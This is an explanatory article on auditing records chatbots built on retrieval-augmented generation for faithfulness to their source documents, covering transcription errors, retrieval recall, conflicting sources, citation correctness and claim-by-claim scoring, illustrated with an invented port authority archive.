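# Auditing whether expert-tuned records chatbots stay faithful to their source documents

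## How a records chatbot works and what faithfulness means

A records chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language from the documents an institution holds. Archives, hospitals, universities and public bodies build them so that people can ask about a collection without first learning its catalogue. A record here means an original document the institution holds, not a transcription or summary of it. The chatbot usually shows citations, and it often keeps changing after launch because subject experts read its answers and send comments. Anyone checking the answers against the records needs to know which parts of the system a sentence can come from.

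Organisations that build records chatbots make strong promises about them. Britain's Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 to answer questions from about 80,000 pages of guidance, and says its answers are "grounded in official government information". The European Parliament, whose archive dashboard gives the public access to more than two million documents, tells citizens they can now "chat directly with the Archive's documents". The National University of Singapore built AI Sense Maker to search 150,000 rare items and research papers, and The Straits Times' *NUS rare collections, research papers to be made searchable through new AI* reported that its search design would ensure that it does not falsify answers. No design of this kind can ensure that, as following one question through such a system shows.

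### One question, start to finish

A hypothetical port authority holds 40,000 inspection records on its piers, cranes and sea walls. It has built a chatbot that answers questions from them, and someone asks why Pier 4 closed in 1987.

Most of the work happened long before the user asked the question. Staff scanned the paper records, and software turned the images into text. This step introduces errors, so archivists at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library correct the text against the page images, as described in *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026). Another program then cut the text into passages, typically a few paragraphs each. The language model receives only passages, never a whole collection, so it matters where the program cuts. A paragraph about Pier 4 that is separated from its heading is hard to find and easy to misread. The developers of GOV.UK Chat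 split web pages into coherent sections and keep the headings attached, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026).

The next step is to build the index. A program called an embedding model converts every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the question about Pier 4 arrives, the system converts it too and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. This is called semantic search, and it can match "why did Pier 4 close" to a report that says "berth taken out of service". Builders often sort the results a second time. At the Government Digital Service, data scientists and content designers worked out weights for every type of document on GOV.UK so that current and relevant pages rank higher. The ranking therefore depends partly on human judgement, and the model will not read a passage that is ranked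 too low.

The system then sends the passages to a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. It sends them in a single long text, called a prompt, which also contains the user's question and instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "answer only from the passages below and cite each one you use". The model then writes the answer and its citations. Having a model answer from passages that a search has just found is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

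In the invented port example, the search finds a 1987 inspection report. The inspector wrote that the piles under Pier 4 were corroded and that the pier had to close. The chatbot answers "corroded piles" and cites the report.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on material they choose. This alters the numbers inside it (its weights). *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an account of a chatbot for civil rights papers at the University of South Carolina, explains that fine-tuning modifies the model, while RAG modifies the information the model receives when it writes. The difference matters to an auditor because RAG at least provides a passage to check. The fine-tuned model in *Lighthouse* can produce an exact answer but cites nothing, so a reader who doubts the answer has to search the archive by hand. Many systems could use both methods,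 along with instructions. Instructions are the easiest part to change, and one new sentence in them can shift answers across the whole collection.

A model set up this way still retains what it learned in its original training. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, reviewed the European Parliament's documents about its archive chatbot. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* describes a trial with thirty questions in French. When asked for a first president, the model answered "Robert Schuman 7", which ICCL thinks is probably the address of a Brussels café that the model had memorised. The answer shows that a chatbot connected to an archive can still output what looks like training data, though one bad answer out of thirty is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

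Experts come last in the chain. At the invented port, three retired inspectors read the answers and comment, and the developers respond by changing an instruction, the ranking, or perhaps the model's weights. In Lighthouse, answers that historians have written and reviewed become part of the system. One cycle of comments and changes is a tuning round, and a release is the fixed version of the whole system (records, index, instructions and model) that users then get. After five rounds, someone asks the port's chatbot the Pier 4 question again. The answer is now "mainly budget cuts", and the citation still points to the 1987 inspection report.

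### Claims and support

That second answer might be true, since the inspectors worked there. But we have to break it into parts to say what is wrong with it.

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a person can check on its own. The phrase "mainly budget cuts" contains at least two claims about the closure: that budget cuts contributed to it, and that they mattered more than anything else. If the inspector had complained about money in the margin, the note might support the first claim but not the second. Small words of degree and cause are easy to skip when checking an answer, but they often express the part that people would dispute.

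A claim also has to make sense on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a conversation about George Harrison. A checker can't verify "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" hardly helps, because Harrison was 25 for only one year of his life. The claim also needs a time, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". Similarly, a checker at the port would expand "corroded piles" into "Pier 4 closed in 1987 because its piles had corroded".

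Once the claim is in that form, Rashkin and colleagues test whether the source supports it. Let *s* be the statement, *t* the time at which it is made, and *P* the parts of the collection that the system offers as its source. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would agree, at a level of confidence chosen beforehand, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test includes the time because some statements, such as "Harrison died over 15 years ago", are false at one date and true at another. For the port's two answers, a hearer would accept "According to the 1987 inspection report, Pier 4 closed because its piles had corroded" but not "According to the 1987 inspection report, Pier 4 closed mainly because of budget cuts". A reader can check this against the report without engineering knowledge.

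The test allows some reasoning. The source passage for the Harrison claim gives his date of birth and the album's release date, and the hearer subtracts one from the other. Another example adds the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings*, which works only for someone who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Readers always use some reasoning or knowledge of their own, and the definition of a supported claim has to allow for that. A supported claim is one that a careful reader would accept on the strength of the records alone.

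Technical records make it hard to decide how much this careful reader may know. If an inspector noted heavy section loss in the piles, a retired colleague understands that the pier is losing the metal that holds it up, while a lay reader sees jargon. It seems right to let the checker know what section loss means, since the record is unreadable otherwise. But it seems wrong to let the checker draw on memories of a 1987 budget meeting, because those are a second source that no user of the chatbot can consult. The boundary won't always be this clear, and an institution would do well to write it down before anyone starts marking answers.

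### Faithful, correct, complete

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether a statement is true. They treat the reliability of the source as a separate matter, to be measured with other tools. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for businesses, makes a similar distinction. It notes that an answer can be faithful but incorrect, or can contain the expected answer along with claims that the evidence does not support. Correctness means agreement with the facts, and the records may contain errors.

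Suppose a user asks the invented port's chatbot who designed the harbour lighthouse, and it names the right engineer from its training data, though none of the 40,000 records mentions him. The answer is correct but unsupported. Another user asks when the port installed its oldest crane. A clerk mistyped 1926 as 1962 in the only record that gives a date, so the chatbot answers 1962. This answer is faithful to the records but false. The remedy is to add a note to the record, where every later reader will find it. If the developers instead train the chatbot to answer 1926, its answer will be true but will contradict its source.

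Omission is harder to catch. In 1991 an inspector set a ten-tonne load limit on Pier 2, and in 1993 another inspector lifted it. When a user asks about the load limit, the chatbot answers that an inspector set it at ten tonnes in 1991, and cites the right page. The answer is accurate and supported, but it leaves the user thinking the limit still applies. This is a failure of completeness, so faithfulness to the records requires both that every claim in the answer is supported and that the answer leaves out nothing in the records that would change it.

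This definition is stricter than what many builders measure under similar names. The Government Digital Service uses "groundedness" for answers that strictly follow the content the search retrieved, and it scores factual accuracy and factual completeness separately. The Pier 2 answer would count as grounded if the search had returned only the 1991 page. Meacham's *Towards Trustworthy AI for Academic Policy Navigation* reports a faithfulness score of 0.9597 for a chatbot that answers from Bournemouth University's code of practice for research degrees. The score comes from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit that compares an answer's claims with the passages the model received. A high score suggests that the model kept to those passages, but it doesn't measure whether the search missed relevant records. In *Orbit AI*, a system can also count as faithful when it acknowledges missing evidence and leaves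 an answerable question unanswered. That refusal fails the completeness condition if the records contain the answer.

Some evidence suggests that completeness should be scored separately. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had experts evaluate medical answers from two models and found that adding a search made both models' answers less complete. Where the retrieved documents did not support the needed content, completeness fell from 64.2 to 62.1 percent for GPT-4o and from 51.3 to 44.8 percent for the smaller Llama-3.1. The first drop is slight and both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do undercut the assumption that giving a model documents can only add to its answers. Live services also produce incomplete answers. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90 percent accuracy,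 up from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark, and explains that an "inaccurate" answer often addresses only some aspects of the question.

In archives, people may also never agree on what is correct. Aydin and colleagues note that "ground truth" is a foreign idea to professional historians, who expect that several accounts of an event can be true together, even when they seem opposed. Pier 4 could easily be such a case. If corrosion made the pier unsafe and a thin budget ruled out the repair, the inspector and his retired colleagues are both right. An auditor who tried to settle why the pier closed would be writing the port's history. Whether the records support the chatbot's sentence is a narrower question, and two people reading the same documents have a decent chance of agreeing on it.

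### The citation is a claim too

A citation indicates that a particular passage supports a particular claim, and people rely heavily on that. Aydin and colleagues cite earlier research in which even randomly generated citations significantly raised users' trust.

Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the claim it is attached to. The chatbot's answer about the crane has a correct citation, since the clerk's page does read 1962. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is false. Their main concern is citation faithfulness, which means that the model used the cited passage to produce the claim and did not attach it afterwards. For a citation to be faithful, they require that the model retrieved the cited document, that the document supports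 the statement, and that it had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have learned the answer in training and then picked a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The printed answer is the same in both cases. Post-rationalization becomes visible only when the cited document doesn't support the answer, for instance when the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share of unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

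At the invented port, the answer "mainly budget cuts" fails on citation correctness, as anyone who opens the report will notice. The mismatch probably arose because the question had not changed, so the search kept returning the same report, while the new wording came from the feedback. The old answer, "corroded piles", is harder to judge because corrosion is a likely guess for any ageing pier, and a model might well have written it without ever receiving the report.

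## From the original record to the passage the model reads

The port's chatbot answers questions about Pier 4 from a transcribed passage, not from the inspector's original page. An answer can match its passage word for word and still misstate the record if the transcription is wrong or another record would have changed the answer. A checker who compares the answer only with the passage will miss both problems.

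### Errors in transcription

To measure transcription errors, someone compares the machine's text with a reference text that a person has checked against the page. The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the reference:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of characters the machine replaced with a different one, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, using words instead of characters.

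If a page reads "Closed 12 March 1987" and the transcription reads "Closed 12 March 1981", one character in twenty is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 5 percent. One word in four is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 25 percent. Both rates would be the same if the transcription read "Clased 12 March 1987", but the date would be correct. Neither rate gives extra weight to dates, names or amounts, which people usually ask records chatbots about.

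*Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a newspaper notice, held in the archive of the cantonal library in Lausanne, that invites butchers and bakers to submit tenders by noon on 22 June. The transcription program read the French word "à" as the digit 4 three times, so "22 Juin à midi" became "22 Juin 4 midi". Anyone who knows French can correct that error, but if a program misreads a 7 as a 1, nobody can tell from the transcription alone.

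The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library chose its transcription model by testing five on a sample of handwritten and typed pages. GPT-5 did best, with a character error rate (CER) of 0.124 and a word error rate (WER) of 0.098. GPT-4.1 was second, at 0.130 and 0.099, and the library uses it because it offered the best balance of quality, cost and throughput. GPT-4o and Mistral OCR both had a CER of 0.154, and DeepSeek had 0.220. Handwriting was the main source of error for every model. Wang and colleagues report only a combined average for typed and handwritten pages, so GPT-4.1 presumably gets more than 13 characters in 100 wrong on handwritten letters.

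In the Roosevelt results, word error is lower than character error for all five models. This is unusual because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong, so word error is normally higher, as it is for every program in the Lausanne tests. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference or give their sample size. Their ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the error rates themselves.

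Wang and colleagues also compared the transcriptions with the reference texts using embeddings, the numerical representations that semantic search uses. The strongest models scored 0.94 or higher out of 1, which they take as confirmation that the text is ready for retrieval. That seems fair for search, but a high score doesn't show that the text is accurate enough to quote. A transcription with the wrong year would probably score almost as well, since the sentence is still about the same thing.

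The library holds about 300,000 records and adds transcriptions to its search index before archivists review them. Archivists correct records afterwards and can withdraw a bad one at any time. The software keeps the model's original output and stores every correction as a new version, along with who made it and when, which is what an auditor would want. But until someone reviews a transcription, the library's chat service for researchers can answer from text that no person has compared with the page. The museum's talking Roosevelt figure uses only a subset of records that curators have reviewed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that leftover errors may affect answers, and they did not measure how faithful the answers are. An institution that also indexes transcriptions before review could at least show next to each citation whether anyone has reviewed the transcription.

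Language models also make different transcription errors from older software, which tends to make visible ones such as broken words and stray symbols. When the Lighthouse team at the University of South Carolina ran pilot tests on handwritten historical documents, the language models' transcripts were often fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. Aydin and colleagues preferred losing information to inventing it, so they cleaned up the transcripts that conventional software had made in 2018 instead. They report no sample size or scores, so this is practitioners' experience more than a measurement. Still, one would expect such errors from a program that has learned to write plausible text. At the invented port, a language model might read a faint "Hallem" as the more common name "Hallam". The archive would then list an inspector who never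 existed, and the real inspector's granddaughter would find nothing about him.

The cautious choice also has drawbacks. Aydin and colleagues discarded transcripts that were empty, duplicated or mostly unreadable. In one case a printed page had yielded only two words. Cleaning reduced the text of the collection they used from about 6.75 million to 5.68 million tokens (words or parts of words), a fall of 16 percent. Much of the discarded text was surely worthless, but a bad transcript may belong to a good page, and the chatbot can no longer answer from that page. The team also corrected spelling with the help of Wikipedia articles on Southern and civil rights history. This could change an obscure local name into a famous one, which is the kind of error they were trying to avoid.

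Konstantinidis and colleagues tested how well language models can correct transcriptions. They transcribed 94 newspaper snippets by hand, ran five transcription programs on them, and had ten language models correct the results. The best program on its own had a character error rate (CER) of 2.90 percent and a word error rate (WER) of 12.49 percent. Correction by the best model lowered these to 1.53 and 4.93 percent, which still left about one word in twenty wrong. One of the smaller models raised another program's CER from 3.66 to 4.80 percent because it tended to add text instead of repairing what was there. The snippets were print, so the gains may not carry over to handwriting.

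Cleaner text made surprisingly little difference to search. Konstantinidis and colleagues put 384 questions to the archive and scored how well the system ranked the results. Correcting the text lowered the score for their combined keyword and semantic search from 74.4 to 69.7 out of 100, though it raised a separate score for correct answers by one to two points. Having a second model re-sort the results of the uncorrected search raised the ranking score from 74.4 to 84.9. They conclude that a language model can often make up for transcription errors. This is plausible for a garbled word in a readable sentence, but a wrong year in a clean sentence has no visible sign of error, so a chatbot can reliably find the right page and still repeat the wrong date from it.

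### What the search leaves out

The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*. Let *G* be the set of passages in the collection that are relevant to a question. Recall at *k* is the share of them that appear among the first *k* results:

recall@k = (number of passages from *G* in the top *k*) / (number of passages in *G*)

If three of the port's passages bear on the closure of Pier 4 and the top five results include two of them, recall at 5 is 2/3. Researchers average this over many questions. The formula requires knowing *G*, the number of relevant passages, which is easy in a test set because each question's relevant passages are already marked. No one has read all 40,000 of the port's records to find those about the Pier 4 closure, so an auditor there has to estimate recall from samples, as lawyers do when they look for missed documents.

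Test results on historical archives are mixed. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes a system built for such archives, in which a language model plans several searches, reads the results, and accepts or rejects each one. The test used 1,752 questions about 3,386 French documents from 1887, a mix of parliamentary debates and Paris newspapers. Recall at 10 was 0.856, so on average about one relevant document in seven was missing from the first ten results.

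Simpler systems do much worse. In *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested search methods on 5,443 passages from the diaries of Fort Zeelandia, a seventeenth-century Dutch post in Taiwan. History students wrote 173 questions and marked the passages that answered them. When a question needed several passages, no search method had a recall at 5 above 0.28. Recall was about twice as high for questions that a single passage could answer.

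Some of the loss happens when a program cuts records into passages. Suppose an inspector describes corrosion under a pier for two paragraphs and then writes, "None of this applies to the north side." If the cut falls before that sentence, the model receives a passage that appears to cover the whole pier, and it will write an answer that the passage supports but that is wrong. Builders reduce the risk by letting neighbouring passages overlap. Lin and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens that shared 128 with the next one. The hospital handbook system in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) searches passages of 160 words, each with its section heading attached, but then gives the model the surrounding section and its neighbours. If a handbook is under 80,000 characters, the model receives all of it. Neither team measured how much is lost in the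 cutting. An auditor can get some idea by repeating a failed question with the entire record in the prompt.

Old vocabulary is a problem for most embedding models because they learned mainly from modern text. A port inspector in 1910 might have written "camber" where a user today types "small dock". Bian and colleagues cite earlier research in which semantic search failed systematically on historical vocabulary, while keyword search combined with re-sorting the results did better. However, keyword search works only if the user knows the old word or the document contains the new one.

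Bian and colleagues compared the top 20 documents from each method and found that, on average, only 19 percent of the distinct documents appeared in both lists. The combined search found 78.9 percent of the relevant documents, compared with 70.1 percent for the better method alone. Of the relevant documents in the combined result, 28.8 percent were found by only one method. An audit should therefore phrase some questions in modern words and some in the words of the period, since a chatbot may do well on one kind and badly on the other.

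Dates go missing because a page often gives its date only in the heading, or because the date is only in the catalogue. Lin and colleagues tested the use of catalogue data on a second collection, the gazette of the Taiwan Provincial Council, which has 228,135 documents and a detailed catalogue. When they added catalogue data to each passage before indexing, recall for keyword search rose from 0.21 to 0.48. The fields that describe content, such as the title and abstract, helped most. When they used the catalogue only to re-sort results the search had already found, recall fell as low as 0.08. These figures are rough because the test had just 56 questions, but the gap is large.

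Catalogue dates can mislead. Lin and colleagues print one gazette record whose catalogue entry is dated 26 March 1990, but its text dates the councillor's question to 14 August of year 79 in Taiwan's official calendar, which is also 1990. A user who asks what the councillor raised in August 1990 could miss the record either because the catalogue dates it to March or because the text doesn't contain "1990".

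Semantic search in particular has trouble with superseded records. The port's notes on Pier 2 from 1991 and 1993, which set and then lifted the load limit, would use nearly the same words. Both would score as similar to a question about the limit, and the scores wouldn't show which one is in force. Ranking newer records higher helps people who need the current limit but makes it harder to find out what the limit was in 1992. It is better to store with each record what replaced it and when, though someone who understands the records has to add that information. Auditors can test for the problem by choosing facts that changed and asking about both the earlier and the later date.

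### When sources disagree

If a collection contains several authorities on the same subject, the right answer can be unsettled even when the documents are transcribed perfectly and split cleanly into passages. Li and colleagues studied this problem using 102 patient handbooks from 23 American transplant centres and 1,115 questions, mostly from patient forums and the websites of medical organisations. Typical subjects were when it is safe to become pregnant and how often to have blood tests.

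The design removes the effect of chance in retrieval by having a language model answer each question separately from every handbook that could apply, using only that handbook. The model answered general questions from all 102 handbooks and questions about a particular organ only from the handbooks for that organ. This produced 48,056 answers. A judge model then compared the answers to each question in pairs, for a total of 5,730,465 pairs.

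In 78.9 percent of the pairs, at least one handbook did not cover the subject. That left 1.2 million pairs for the judge model to compare. It classified 75.4 percent as compatible but covering different details, 7.1 percent as giving the same advice, and 12.9 percent as differing in a way that would change what a patient does. For example, one centre recommends exercise six weeks after a transplant, and another recommends waiting eight to twelve weeks. Less than 0.1 percent were direct contradictions.

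So a chatbot that searches all these handbooks together could give a patient a well-supported, correctly cited answer from the handbook of a hospital that didn't treat her. Going by these numbers, the more common danger is that the search picks a handbook that skips the subject. The chatbot may then tell her there is no guidance when her own centre has written a page of it.

The 12.9 percent figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests. Two people labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed on 146. Li and colleagues compared the judge model with the people only on those 146 pairs, where it matched them 87.7 percent of the time, so the comparison leaves out the 54 pairs that people found difficult. Most of the judge model's errors involved pairs that the people had called merely different in detail, and the boundary between differences in detail and differences that matter is the most important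 one here. The number of disagreements also depends a good deal on how the judge model is asked. When the researchers had it give only a label, it moved 31 of 40 pairs from "differs in a way that matters" to "compatible".

At least one pair of handbooks really disagreed on 55.6 percent of the general questions, but this figure also needs care. With 102 handbooks, there are 5,151 pairs per question, and only one has to disagree for the question to count. The study required an answer from every handbook, so it measures how much answers could depend on the source. How often users of a real service receive a different answer for this reason depends on how that service searches.

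An earlier version of Li and colleagues' system used a weaker search and a smaller model. In the newer version, the share of handbooks that seemed not to address a question fell by 13.6 percentage points, and the share of questions with some disagreement rose by 15.9, because better search found disagreements that the older system had missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the search misses a paragraph in one handbook, two centres that agree can also appear to differ. An auditor who finds two conflicting answers should open both sources before reporting that the institution's records conflict.

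How to handle a real conflict depends on the collection. A hospital should probably limit the search to the handbook its own patients receive. An archive usually can't choose one record over another. If two of the port's inspectors gave different depths for the same berth in the same month, an answer that reports only one depth is incomplete, even if its citation is accurate.

### The right passage and a wrong answer

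The model can also make mistakes when every earlier step has worked. Lin and colleagues tested this by skipping the search and giving GPT-4o the passages that the history students had marked as correct. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers and took off one point for each unsupported or irrelevant statement.

Supplying the correct passages instead of using ordinary search cut the average deduction per answer from 0.68 points to 0.26 on the Fort Zeelandia questions and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the gazette. Better passages clearly help, but 0.26 points over 173 answers still comes to 45 faulty statements. The score counts irrelevant statements as well as unsupported ones, and some of the 45 were only irrelevant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

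A partial improvement in search may not help on this measure. When Lin and colleagues added the descriptive catalogue data to the gazette passages, the answers contained many more facts from the correct passages, but the average deduction rose from 0.25 to 0.32 points. With 56 questions, that is a difference of four statements, which is too small to show that the catalogue data did harm. Still, an institution can't assume that fixing its search will eliminate unsupported statements.

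The individual errors are more instructive than the averages. In one gazette answer, almost everything came from the correct passage, which was fifth in the results. But the model took the name of the council session from the first result's catalogue entry and wrongly attached it to the content of the fifth. Both pieces of information were in the prompt, so a checker who only looked for each phrase somewhere in the passages would miss the error.

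In another gazette answer, the model reported councillors' questions and requests as measures that the government had carried out. Many archival documents could lead to the same mistake, because petitions, minutes and inspection reports mostly record what somebody wanted. If an inspector asked the port for new piles, a chatbot could easily answer that the port had installed them.

The model can also omit material at this stage. One Fort Zeelandia question concerned a Dutch plan in 1633 to stop a local chief from travelling to Japan. The correct passage was at the top of the results, but the answer left out part of it and lost marks. The same entry records a decision to attack and burn Chinese ships, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the model tends to avoid violent material. This is a guess about a single answer, but if it is right, the archives most at risk are those of wars, prisons and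 colonial governments.

### Tracing a failure to its source

An auditor who finds a wrong answer needs to know which part of the system produced it, because each part needs a different repair. Rewriting the model's instructions won't correct a misread date, and retyping a record won't help if the search never returns it.

The auditor first reads the original page, or a good image of it, and writes down what the answer should have been before looking at anything the software produced. The auditor then compares the stored transcription with the page. If they differ in a way that matters to the answer, the fault is in the transcription. If the transcription is sound, the auditor checks the passages the model received for this question. If a needed passage is missing, the fault is in the search, which includes splitting records into passages. If the passages were accurate and sufficient but the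 answer still departs from them, the fault is in how the model wrote the answer.

Four invented cases from the port show how this works.

| Original page | Stored transcription | Passages the model received | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closed 12 March 1987" | "Closed 12 March 1981" | The misread line | The pier closed in 1981 | Transcription |
| A 1993 note lifts the load limit | Accurate | Only the 1991 note | The limit is ten tonnes | Search |
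| An inspector asks for new piles | Accurate | The full request | The port replaced the piles | Writing |
| A report signed "Hallem" | "Hallam" | Nothing from this report | No inspector called Hallem appears in the records | Transcription, which then caused a search failure |

One fault often leads to another. When this happens, it makes sense to record the earliest fault, correct it, and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, there was a second fault. When the cause is unclear, the auditor can give the model the correct passage by hand, as Lin and colleagues did, and see whether the error disappears. It is better to try this several times, because the model may word its answer differently each time.

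None of this is possible unless the system logs at least the passages in the order the model received them and the version of each transcription. The auditor also needs frozen copies of the collection so that a later correction doesn't erase the evidence. Systems that run several searches also need to log the documents the model rejects. Bian and colleagues traced every relevant document that their system missed and found that in 36.8 percent of cases the search had found the document but the language model had then classified it as irrelevant. Without a record of those rejections, an auditor would blame the index for documents the model rejected.

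The reference has to be the original page, because any later text may already contain the error. If an auditor marks the port's answers against the stored transcriptions, the wrong date "1981" and its citation both get full marks. A judge model that scores claims against passages will also pass them, and so will a second judge model. All of these checks rely on the same misreading, so adding more of them only increases confidence in the wrong date.

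Using the page also separates the clerk's errors from the scanning software's. The clerk mistyped the date of the port's oldest crane as 1962 instead of 1926, so a chatbot that repeats 1962 is faithful to the record. If the page had 1926 and the scanning software produced 1962, the chatbot would be misstating the record, and the port should correct the transcription. The two answers look identical to the user and to anyone who reads only the transcription.

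Reading originals is slow, and on handwritten pages it takes skill. Two competent readers may disagree about a faint digit, in which case the audit should say that the record is unclear. Few institutions can check every claim this way. But one small error in a name, a date, a quantity or a word such as "not" can reverse an answer. For claims that depend on these details, the auditor should open the image even when the transcription reads well.

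## Checking each claim in an answer against the records

Finding the cause of one wrong answer helps the developers fix it. An institution also needs to know how often its chatbot is wrong, so it has to mark many answers by the same rules. It makes sense to mark each claim instead of the whole answer, because a long answer can contain seven correct claims and one wrong one.

### Splitting, searching and labelling

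The checker starts by splitting the answer into claims and rewriting each one so that it makes sense on its own. The score depends on how finely the checker splits the answer. One checker may treat "Pier 4 closed on 12 March 1987" as a single claim, while another separates the year from the day. If only the day is wrong, the first checker scores the sentence 0 percent and the second scores it 50 percent. An institution should therefore write down a splitting rule before it compares scores. A sensible rule treats every date, quantity and cause as a separate claim, and keeps words such as "probably" in the claim they qualify.

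The checker then looks for evidence, first in the cited record, then in the other passages the model received, and finally in a fresh search of the collection. The fresh search is needed because the chatbot sometimes cites a poor source for a claim that a better record supports, and the checker could otherwise mark that claim as unsupported.

The checker then labels each claim as supported, contradicted if the records rule it out, or not found if the checker finds no evidence either way. Contradicted and not-found claims both count as unsupported, but keeping them separate helps when looking for causes. A misread date or a superseded record tends to produce a contradiction. A claim that appears nowhere in the collection is more likely to come from the model's training or from an expert's comment.

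A "not found" label also depends on how thorough the search was, so the checker should record which searches failed, and a colleague should try different search terms before the label becomes final.

### A Pier 4 answer, marked in full

Suppose the port's chatbot gives this answer: "Pier 4 closed on 12 March 1987 because its outer and inner piles had corroded. The port had postponed repairs in 1986, and this delay led to the closure. The pier reopened in 1989 for small boats only." The chatbot cites the inspection report for the first sentence, the port's minutes for the second, and nothing for the third.

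The checker finds four relevant records. The inspection report, dated 9 March 1987, reads: "Outer piles badly corroded. Inner piles probably the same, could not reach them. Pier must close." A notice announces the closure on 12 March. The 1986 minutes contain the line "Repairs to Pier 4 held over to next year". A later notice opens the pier to small craft only, from 1 May 1990.

| Claim | Evidence in the records | Label | Does the cited record support it? |
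|---|---|---|---|
| Pier 4 closed on 12 March 1987 | The closure notice gives this date | Supported | No, the report predates the closure |
| Its outer piles had corroded | The report describes this | Supported | Yes |
| Its inner piles had corroded | The report has "probably" | Not found | No |
| Corrosion was the reason for the closure | The report describes the corrosion and orders the closure | Supported | Yes |
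| The port postponed repairs in 1986 | The minutes record this | Supported | Yes |
| The delay led to the closure | Nothing connects the two | Not found | No |
| The pier reopened in 1989 | The later notice gives 1990 | Contradicted | No citation |
| It reopened for small boats only | The later notice sets this limit | Supported | No citation |

The claim about the inner piles is easy to pass by mistake because nearly every word of it is in the report. But the inspector wrote "probably" because he couldn't reach those piles, and the claim omits that word, so it presents his guess as a finding. With "probably" included, the claim would have been supported.

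The claim about the delay links two accurate statements with a cause that no record mentions, though an engineer might find that cause likely. A careful reader may do some reasoning, such as subtracting dates to get George Harrison's age, because everyone who does the subtraction gets the same result. But to decide whether repairs in 1986 would have kept the pier open, a reader would have to know how far the corrosion had gone by then.

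The records support the closing date, but the answer cites a report written three days earlier, which doesn't confirm it. The checker therefore needs to mark support and citation separately.

### Turning the labels into scores

The basic score is the supported share:

supported share = supported claims / all claims

For this answer it is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Two more fractions describe the citations:

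citation precision = correct citations / all citations

citation recall = claims fully supported by their own citations / all claims

A citation counts once for each claim it accompanies, which gives six here. Three are correct, so citation precision is 50 percent. Citation recall is 3/8, or 37.5 percent, because the two uncited claims also count against it. An auditor needs both figures because a chatbot can have perfect precision and poor recall if it cites one claim correctly and leaves the rest uncited. Attaching every record to every claim can produce good recall with poor precision.

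Several research tools compute versions of these fractions. FActScore splits a text into small facts and measures the share that a reliable source supports. The RAGAS faithfulness score is similar but checks claims against the retrieved passages, so it would count the accurate claim about small boats as unsupported if the search had missed the 1990 notice. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, popularized citation precision and recall and works sentence by sentence.

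Scores with similar names can measure quite different things. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, had six older models answer 90 programming questions from textbooks. Their adapted FActScore uses software to split each answer into clauses, turn them into embeddings, and count a clause as faithful if its similarity to some clause in the textbook is above 0.7. It does not check whether the textbook supports what the clause says. The median answer scored 22 to 40 percent, depending on the model, even though the prompt told the models to give a textbook page for every statement. Meacham's university chatbot had a RAGAS score of about 0.96, but the difference between these scores does not show that it is more than twice as faithful.

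The cut-off of 0.7 matters a great deal. Sovrano and Bacchelli report that with a cut-off well below two thirds, a clause passes if it shares only a subject or a verb with the textbook, and even material outside the book's scope scores 100 percent. At 0.9 and above, the method rejects many clauses it should accept. As with transcriptions, a wrong year barely changes the similarity, so this method would probably pass "reopened in 1989".

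None of these fractions measures omission, so completeness needs its own score. The checker lists beforehand what the records require an answer to include, then counts how many of those items the answer contains.

### What a score of 97 percent can hide

Suppose the port improves its chatbot until 97 percent of claims are supported. This sounds like a system that almost never misleads anyone, but users read answers, and each answer contains several claims. If answers have eight claims and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

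1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

So about 22 percent of answers contain something the records don't support.

Errors in one answer are rarely independent, though. If the search returns the wrong inspection report, every claim drawn from that report may be wrong, and one misread year can spoil three claims. In an audit of 100 answers with eight claims each, a score of 97 percent leaves 24 unsupported claims. These could all be in three answers or spread over 24, one in each. If Meacham's chatbot also made eight claims per answer, its score could mean anywhere from about 4 to 32 faulty answers in 100. It is better to count the faulty answers directly and report that number beside the share of supported claims.

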